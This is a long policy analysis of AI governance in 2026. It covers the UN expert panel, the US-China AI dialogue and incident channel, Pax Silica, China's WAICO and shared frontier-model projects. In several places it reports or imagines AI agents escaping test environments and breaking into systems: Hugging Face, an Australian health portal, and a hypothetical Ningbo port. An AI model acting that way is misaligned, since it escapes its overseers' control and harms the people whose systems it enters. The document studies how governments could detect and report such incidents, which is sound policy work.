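At the UN, a state with no AI institute can question the states that have one. The UN's expert panel has also given every member state the same evidence. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel said that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. A state without its own laboratory, such as Moldova, can cite this finding in talks with American officials.

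But the UN is slow. About 21 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the panel's first report. In that report, the panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown to between 8 and 38 times its original size over those 21 months. The panel can work much faster now that it exists, as shown by its thematic brief, which came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

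The UN could also act without consensus, because the Assembly can decide by vote. In November 2026, for example, an Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI, including the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian media give 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

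Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, said the West had opposed both wider access to AI and a warning against monopolies, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The governments that voted against Russia's resolution gave other reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, Canada's objections were mainly procedural, and the EU said the text prejudged a separate UN process. They may also have disliked voting for a text that Russia had written with Belarus, North Korea and others.

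Norway voted against the text affirming the UN's role in AI, two months after asking UN members to explore a new AI institution. So even governments that want the UN to do more on AI won't accept every text that gives it a larger role. A majority also can't replace the states whose institutes and companies would do the work.

The UN is also short of technical staff. It has some relevant experience, since the ITU has long written telecommunications standards and held a workshop on AI testing in Geneva in July, but no UN body has published a test of a frontier model like the ones the British and American institutes run. Participation also costs money, and an invitation to all 193 members is worth less if some can't afford to send anyone who understands the subject. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next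 Dialogue.

### What a new institution would need

The Call for Control describes an institution that would convene states when models reach capability thresholds, and those thresholds may be the hardest part to get right. Suppose it convened states whenever a model completed a simulated network attack, like the one the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3, at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time will fail all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, so the institution would miss it about 35 per cent of the time. Thirty attempts would reduce this to about 4 per cent but require three times as much testing.

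States would also have to agree on how to run the test. In the Network's reading test, the American score was nine points above the British one because the instructions differed. With a threshold between the two scores, only the American team would have called a meeting.

Someone then has to report the result to the institution. If it has no laboratory, it depends on national institutes, and the states that host developers would have to accept a duty to notify it. A report should trigger the meeting automatically, because a host state that could block the meeting would be tempted to do so whenever its own company was responsible. Governments also need to decide beforehand what the meeting can do, such as share a warning or ask a developer to delay a release.

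The least ambitious proposals don't require a new authority. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes how national rules in several countries, including the United States and China, are converging on similar safeguards, such as testing before release and protecting model weights. Governments can start on this approach immediately, but it offers little to a state whose own laws can't reach the developers, and nobody would be responsible for calling meetings.

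*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that states should begin with narrow, practical instruments, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. One is a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting incidents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so with a 72-hour deadline from that date, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. That would still have been eight weeks after the breach, because most of the delay came before the team recorded it. A reporting rule therefore needs to be paired with a rule on how closely companies monitor their agents.

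The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes building on the UN itself, with a step-by-step roadmap for the Dialogue to identify the most urgent subjects and turn them into workable plans. If that work led to a treaty, states could set broad duties in the main text and put details that age quickly, such as test thresholds, in annexes that they could amend without a new round of ratifications. Given how long the Council of Europe's convention has waited for five ratifications, thresholds in the main text could be out of date before they took effect.

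Campaigners want firmer limits, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that would hold all advanced AI providers to shared thresholds. A ban on a specific behaviour, such as a model copying itself without permission, is easier to explain to a parliament than a test score, but no easier to check, since inspectors would still need to see what happens inside a company.

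Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes requiring developers to show their national regulators that a system won't cross agreed red lines. An international body would coordinate the regulators and could later set standards and verification methods. States could make access to their markets depend on compliance, which would give companies from non-participating states a reason to follow the rules. The EU could credibly threaten to deny access, but Kazakhstan or Moldova could do so only as part of a larger group. Any group that tried this would risk a trade dispute with the United States.

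Under any of the more ambitious designs, an institution without the United States and China would have no right to see unreleased models from those countries' companies. The two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's figures. The American representative told the Assembly in February that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The institution could still begin with models that anyone can download, which would give its staff practice and member states results they could use.

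## How did the United States and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel?

In September 2026 the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up an incident channel, through which either government would warn the other of a serious AI incident. The Chinese version of the agreement is three sentences long. Outside experts from the two countries had been discussing the subject for seven years, but trade negotiators reached the agreement, and they left almost everything about how the channel will work to be decided later.

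### From expert talks to Geneva

In 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, a subject on which the two governments had no regular talks. Scientists later held their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Former officials took part in these meetings and could pass ideas on. It is hard to say how much the experts mattered, because neither government credits them in its list of results from 2026.

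American and Chinese officials held talks on AI only after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them near San Francisco in November 2023, late in a year that had begun with a quarrel over a Chinese balloon. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans, from the National Security Council and the State Department, raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

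In November 2024, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the talks. Neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine, so they had to give up little to make the promise. Still, the presidents had agreed on a statement, which their officials had failed to do in Geneva.

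### Three meetings in 2026

Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists among the results a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* goes through the rest of the list, from rare earths to Boeing aircraft, and includes no item on AI. But the summit did give officials a date in September for which they had to prepare something.

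By then AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and the heads of several American AI companies were asking for stricter regulation. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments first reacted with suspicion. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race. Chinese state-backed media dismissed warnings by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

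The first exchange on AI took place the weekend before Xi's visit, during trade talks in the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it on 21 September. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. That is why both governments then promised a "next" exchange in the autumn.

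At the White House on 24 September, Xi suggested to Trump that their governments keep discussing AI's "risks and benefits" and jointly prevent its "misuse or malicious use", according to ChinaTechNews. The phrase "risks and benefits" appeared in both governments' lists within two days, so officials had probably agreed on it in advance. The governments agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of incidents, but neither list includes Xi's proposal to prevent misuse jointly.

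### The White House text and the Chinese text

The White House published the American list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight Washington time on 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its main points, and ChinaTechNews quotes the same wording on the dialogue and the channel. China's Foreign Ministry published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), about seven hours later. AI is the seventh of its eight items.

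| Subject | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such item; "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | The sides "agree on the establishment of" the China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | The same, related to AI |
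| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
| Military matters | Trump argued for arms control talks with Russia and China | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" |

The two lists match closely on substance. The last row shows a difference of emphasis more than a dispute, since CBS News reported that both governments wanted faster work on military crisis communications. The different dates hardly matter either, though a December meeting would be late under both versions.

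The two governments disagree about what to call the technology. After the talks, Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. A diplomat might say this to avoid a quarrel without adopting the term. Chinese officials have continued to say "AI" since then.

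Neither name makes clear which incidents an official should report. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people in almost every field, and none of the break-ins of 2026 would qualify under that definition. The White House plainly means something that exists now, since it applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies". "AI" is too broad, because it also covers face recognition and self-driving taxis, which don't call for urgent alerts. The two governments can keep their own names for the dialogue, but they will need a shared definition for alerts.

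### Why did the Treasury lead?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in trade talks with China, pushed for the channel at the pre-summit meetings, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither government explains in its list why AI went to the trade negotiators. The most likely reason is that they met more often. September's trade round was the eighth, while the AI track that began in Geneva had met once. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart also report to presidents who wanted results to announce, and an agreement to talk about AI required a smaller concession than a tariff cut.

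The trade talks also gave both sides a reason to keep negotiating. Their tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and they extended it by two months.

This arrangement has two drawbacks. First, neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry tests AI models. The American institute that does, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. The two governments will have to bring in technical staff before they can compare tests, which Bessent says he wants. Second, the AI dialogue could end if the trade truce collapses. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) consider the détente fragile because of new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington.

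The two governments also want the dialogue for different reasons. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun links it to China's wish for the UN to play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Bessent's agenda is narrower and covers risks that both governments have reason to worry about, whatever their views on the UN. He has suggested discussing agents that nobody can control and keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state groups.

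### The understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In an interview with the broadcaster CNBC the next day, Bessent described their understanding on military decisions in two ways, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. One was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second covers only the order to begin a major operation.

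VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi had said much the same at the White House in September.

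Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. But the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is stronger evidence of agreement because both governments published it, although it covers much less. If a Chinese commander let software choose targets, American officials would have no text to cite. Even with a text, they would need to define "involved", since an officer who approves 200 targets in a minute is involved in some sense.

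Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on AI's recommendations if its use has no clear limits. He also thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The dialogue could usefully begin with such scenarios, since officials can discuss invented ones without revealing anything about their own weapons.

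### Did the November session take place?

Officials had raised expectations before Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, which was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, the talks were expected but had not yet taken place.

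There is no public confirmation that the session happened. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the dialogue or the channel. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials may have met on AI without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the session, which would be a very low standard.

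Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reports of the planned meeting don't list AI as an item. It could come up through the "action plan" for the relationship, which the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. The trade truce ends on 10 January and may take priority over AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI and might build some trust first.

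### How would an incident channel work?

A working channel needs at least a company that reports incidents, a threshold for notifying the other government, a contact point, a message and a reply. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the two governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He also expects that they will need dedicated technical staff.

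In a hypothetical incident, an American company is testing an agent that gets out of its test environment and into the booking system of a container port in Ningbo, on China's east coast. It changes some files, and the port can't take bookings for six hours, but nobody is hurt.

| Step | What happens in the example | What the two governments have not publicly settled |
|---|---|---|
| Company report | The company tells the US government | Which incidents companies must report, and how fast |
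| Threshold | American officials decide whether China should know | How serious an incident has to be |
| Contact point | They send a warning to a named office in Beijing | Which office sends and which receives |
| Message | They give the time, the place and what the agent did, and state that it was an accident | Whether they must name the model and explain how it got in |
| Reply | Beijing confirms receipt and asks for logs | Whether it owes a reply, and what each side refrains from meanwhile |

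Negotiators could take a long time just to agree on how serious an incident must be before it is reported. Triolo thinks that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country is a likely trigger, and the port case meets that test. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Port officials in Ningbo could consider six hours without bookings serious while American officials honestly disagreed. A low threshold would produce a flood of messages, as OpenAI's notices to dozens of organisations suggest. With a high threshold, Australia might never have heard about the incident involving its health portal, because the known damage was small.

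Some incidents should skip most of these steps. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that if AI affected nuclear command and control, the news should quickly reach both leaders. The staff who handle port bookings therefore need a way to send urgent messages to their superiors at any hour.

Whether the channel is useful may depend on how quickly companies must report incidents to their government. Suppose the company notices the escape after 9 hours and takes 12 more to confirm it and tell the government, and officials then need 6 hours to agree on a message, so the warning arrives after 27 hours. If the port's engineers trace the intrusion to an American server after 20 hours, Chinese officials will have spent 7 hours wondering whether they are under attack. If the company had to report a suspected escape within 4 hours of noticing it, the warning would arrive after 19 hours, an hour before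 the engineers traced the intrusion. Current deadlines in the two countries differ widely. A California law of 2025 gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while China's cyber regulator requires reports of serious network incidents within hours.

A channel can also make silence more dangerous. Suppose Chinese officials find the intrusion and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe Washington would warn them of a real accident 80 per cent of the time, and that an attacker would send a false warning 10 per cent of the time. A warning raises the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. Silence lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 per cent. Yet Washington may be silent only because the company hasn't told it anything, just as Australia's own institute was told nothing for weeks. So the channel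 should carry questions as well as warnings, and "we don't know yet" should be an acceptable answer.

Openly released models also make it harder to decide which government should report an incident. Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But if criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank, Beijing may know less about the incident than the bank does. A rule based on who made the model would then require Beijing to warn of an attack it might not know about.

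### Three precedents

Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teletype link. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis. They chose teletype so that each side would receive exact written words. Two later agreements dealt with more routine dangers. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for their ships and aircraft, which had repeatedly come close to colliding. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986.

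| | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | 1986 notification convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, Soviet Union | United States, Soviet Union | Open to all states; the US and China both belong |
| Who communicates | Leaders | Naval officers and attachés | National contact points and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| When they must | Never; leaders choose | Before dangerous activities at sea, and after incidents | When a release could matter for safety in another state |
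| Contents | Anything | Agreed signals, warnings and details of incidents | Time, place, nature and likely spread of the accident |
| Limits on conduct | None | Yes, such as a ban on simulated attacks on the other side's ships | None |

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September most resembles the hotline, because they didn't say when to use it. Such an arrangement can work for leaders. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help it. The Soviets might otherwise have taken the planes for an intervention in the war. An AI channel would serve the same purpose if it let a government explain an alarming event before the other side reached its own conclusion. The hotline was ready in 1967 partly because operators had been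 sending test messages every hour for almost four years.

The naval agreement worked at a lower level. Officers from both sides met every year to review recent incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped many other contacts. A comparable AI agreement would contain rules of conduct, such as a ban on either country's companies letting agents in training act on live systems in the other country. Such a rule would go well beyond the September texts, but it would have covered the port in Ningbo before anything went wrong.

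For accidents, the closest model is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Governments adopted it five months after Chernobyl, without first agreeing on a precise threshold for reporting. It requires a state to give notice of a release that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. It also lists what a notice must contain and requires every member to name a contact point. China and the United States have had these duties since the late 1980s, so their lawyers would find most of a similar text on AI familiar.

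The comparison with Chernobyl has limits. Swedish instruments detected the fallout before Moscow admitted the accident, so it could not have stayed secret, but an AI agent inside a foreign server may leave traces that nobody looks for. The Chernobyl reactor also belonged to the state that had to report the accident, whereas Washington would depend on private companies. Finally, the convention lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The United States and China would probably want the same freedom for military AI, which would exclude some of the incidents most likely to start a war.

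### Is such a channel worth having?

VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up, so it has little wish to accept limits. In the interview in which he announced the understanding on military decisions, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who holds that view will hesitate to tell Beijing exactly how an American agent got into a port.

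Sceptics can also point to China's record with crisis lines. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A crisis line can do harm if one side relies on it and the other won't answer.

Even McGuire accepts that talking could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that makes states less likely to misread each other but doesn't restrict what they may build. An incident channel requires less than most agreements. Each government only has to want the other not to mistake an accident for an attack, and both want that however fiercely they compete. Neither has to slow down, admit inspectors or trust the other's intentions in general. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides can protect the sensitive information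 that passes through it.

The call that China refused in 2023 was between ministers, who can make a political point by declining. A government has less opportunity to make such a point when technical staff exchange routine notes. That protection is only partial, because China also cancelled working-level military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

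The sceptics are probably right about the dialogue's near future, since the two governments have yet to announce even a contact point. But some of the work doesn't depend on better relations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the easiest way to start is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Meanwhile, technicians could exchange a test message every day, as Washington and Moscow once did every hour. They would need two offices and a connection, but the governments wouldn't have to agree on a threshold or on a name for the technology.

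## What do countries without frontier developers ask for, and what would bring them in?

The United States and China are competing for partners even as they talk to each other. In November 2026, China became the first state to approve the treaty that founds its own AI organisation. Later that month, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners. Most of the countries they are courting have no company that builds frontier models. Their governments usually ask for computing power, skills and a say in the rules before they ask for protection from frontier risk, and neither power's offer requires them to do much about that risk.

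### What four governments want

When Cameroon signed the Chinese treaty, its telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said that African countries must not just use technology developed elsewhere or passively accept rules written without them, according to Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA*. Kenya, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would probably agree, but they want different things.

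Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 prioritizes computing infrastructure, data and research. Its president also signed the Call for Control, which asks for wider access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Kenya needs both, since its membership in the Network has not yet led to any documented model runs. It can offer graders who speak Kiswahili.

India has plenty of engineers but is short of chips. In March 2024, its cabinet approved an AI mission with about $1.25 billion over five years, through which the government rents processors to start-ups and researchers below the market price. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also means access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. India has since hosted its own summit and clearly expects to help write the rules.

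Brazil's government worries more about who controls the technology. Its July 2024 plan assigns about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over four years to projects that include language models trained in Portuguese on Brazilian data and one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. A year later, Brazil hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and got the leaders to endorse a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. India and the UAE also endorsed it but have since joined an American coalition, so the statement meant less to them than to Brazil.

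The UAE has money and energy, and it wants advanced American chips. During Trump's visit in 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also builds its own models, though not at the frontier. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), an account of the November meeting by the state news agency WAM, lists secure technology, innovation and economic growth among the country's aims, but does not mention trained evaluators or tests in Arabic.

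All four governments have reason to worry about their supply of advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many each country could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, but the four governments had learned that Washington could limit their access to computing power.

| | Kenya | India | Brazil | UAE |
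|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Infrastructure, skills and a part in testing | Affordable computing power and a role in writing rules | Control over its own technology, with the UN at the centre | Advanced chips and a place as a computing hub |
| Signed the Call for Control at its launch | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Signed the San Francisco Declaration | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signed China's treaty in Shanghai, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

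Each of the four countries has signed a different combination of texts, so a diplomat who treats "the Global South" as one negotiating partner will misjudge at least three of them.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and chips to ports and power. The UAE and the Netherlands attended the launch without signing (KBS World, *Pax Silica*), and India and Brazil were not in the first group (NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*). By June 2026 the members included India, the UAE and 18 other countries, none of them in Africa, as well as the EU (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

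On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK signed the San Francisco Declaration. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agree to protect two things together: "sensitive technologies", whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage, and critical infrastructure, such as the ports, networks and energy systems that AI supply chains run on. The text uses "super intelligence" throughout, and a footnote explains that some participants mean "artificial intelligence" by it. A News reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

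The Pax Silica signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but do not promise anyone chips, models or money. Partners get those through separate deals. The UAE agreed the deal for its campus months before Pax Silica existed, so its membership may be more a result of good relations with Washington than a cause.

The declaration has some bearing on frontier risk. Stolen weights are as hard to control as openly released ones, so better security at data centres in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai would help everyone. One of five proposed working groups would cover AI security and resilience. But no group is assigned to test what models can do, and the text doesn't oblige signatories to warn each other when an agent escapes. According to WAM, the governments have discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, so they still have time to add model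 testing and a duty to warn.

Jeffrey Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The last criticism is hard to dismiss, since a speaker at a Hudson Institute event on Pax Silica said that "American-led systems" should be "the global default". Brazil wants to depend less on American companies, so it is unlikely to find that attractive.

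### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's own answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty there on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

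RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) names the first 29 signatories, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Lesotho and Oman. Eight more signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Thirteen of these 37 countries are African. China now counts 38 founding members. No G7 or EU country was among the first 29, as The Business Times' *Waico* notes. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica and signed the Call for Control, and so far nobody has made it choose among them.

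Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as aligning technical standards, helping systems work together and supporting open-source software. Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* says that the organisation will deal only with civilian AI and that Kazakhstan joined to gain access to expertise and narrow its technology gap. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that, the day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. That is fewer than 40 places each if spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, and a seminar doesn't equip an official to test a frontier model.

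WAICO is still mostly a plan. China was the first member to approve the treaty, and on 10 November EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the treaty takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the treaty, so the date may apply only to the decree. Africtelegraph noted after the July signing that the budget and decision-making bodies were undefined, so Cameroon joined without knowing what it would pay or how much its vote would count.

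At the members' first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian official demanded affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China may find it hard to provide computing power, since American export controls leave it short of advanced chips itself. It can offer models more easily, because Chinese companies already publish some of their best ones. Any government can download Kimi K3, which has weak safeguards, without joining WAICO. Kenya or Brazil could usefully ask WAICO to test such models in members' own languages and publish the results.

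### Building frontier models together

Some researchers think that middle powers, states other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight, should build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them and has no influence over how developers train them, while a state that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries that share the cost can afford a model that none of them could afford alone.

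In 2026, Europe saw how a foreign government can cut off access to a frontier model. On 2 June, Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos 5 model so that they could find weaknesses in their own software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and it did not lift the order until 1 July. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey use the episode to argue that even restored access is not enough, because only those who train a model decide which behaviour to reward. A partnership that trained its own model would have a more direct influence on safety than any declaration has had so far.

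The cost is the first difficulty. Abecassis and colleagues project the hardware cost of the leading computing cluster and the cost of the leading training run as follows, and they warn that the method has serious limitations:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |

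If ten countries split the cost of the 2028 cluster and a single training run equally, each would pay about $2.7 billion, more than twice India's five-year budget for its whole AI mission. Developers also need many experiments and failed attempts for every model they release. The partners would also start far behind. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States.

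The main objection is that copying is cheaper. A government can wait a few months and download an open model that does most of what the best closed ones do. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences may forbid military use, that Washington and Beijing will probably stop the release of open models once these become dangerous enough, and that countries that copy run their economies on weaker tools in the meantime. The second reply is the strongest, because if the releases stopped, a country that had never learned to build models would have nothing to fall back on. But it is a prediction, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI still released an open model, Kimi K3, eight months after the memo appeared. No foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on a Brazilian server, so copying still looks good for most purposes.

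The partnership would not end dependence either, since its data centres would need American-designed chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States and that pooling does not add to it. Training one model across several countries might let the partners use what they have, but nobody has shown that the newest techniques for doing this work at the scale of the largest models.

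The plan is also for countries that already have a good deal of talent, data and computing power. India and the UAE could contribute substantially, and Brazil perhaps could too. Kenya would at best be a junior partner. The members would control their own model, but the project would also add another frontier developer that could lose control of its AI agents.

### How the Montreal Protocol won over reluctant states

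Diplomats have persuaded every country to accept limits on a profitable technology once before. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Few developing countries signed at first. China and India had more than a third of the world's people but very few refrigerators per person. As they grew richer, they could have used enough CFCs to cancel out much of the treaty's benefit.

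The Montreal Protocol's negotiators penalized states that stayed out and gave developing countries an incentive to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also products that contained them. A non-member could keep trading only if it showed that it complied with the rules. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay their own cuts by ten years.

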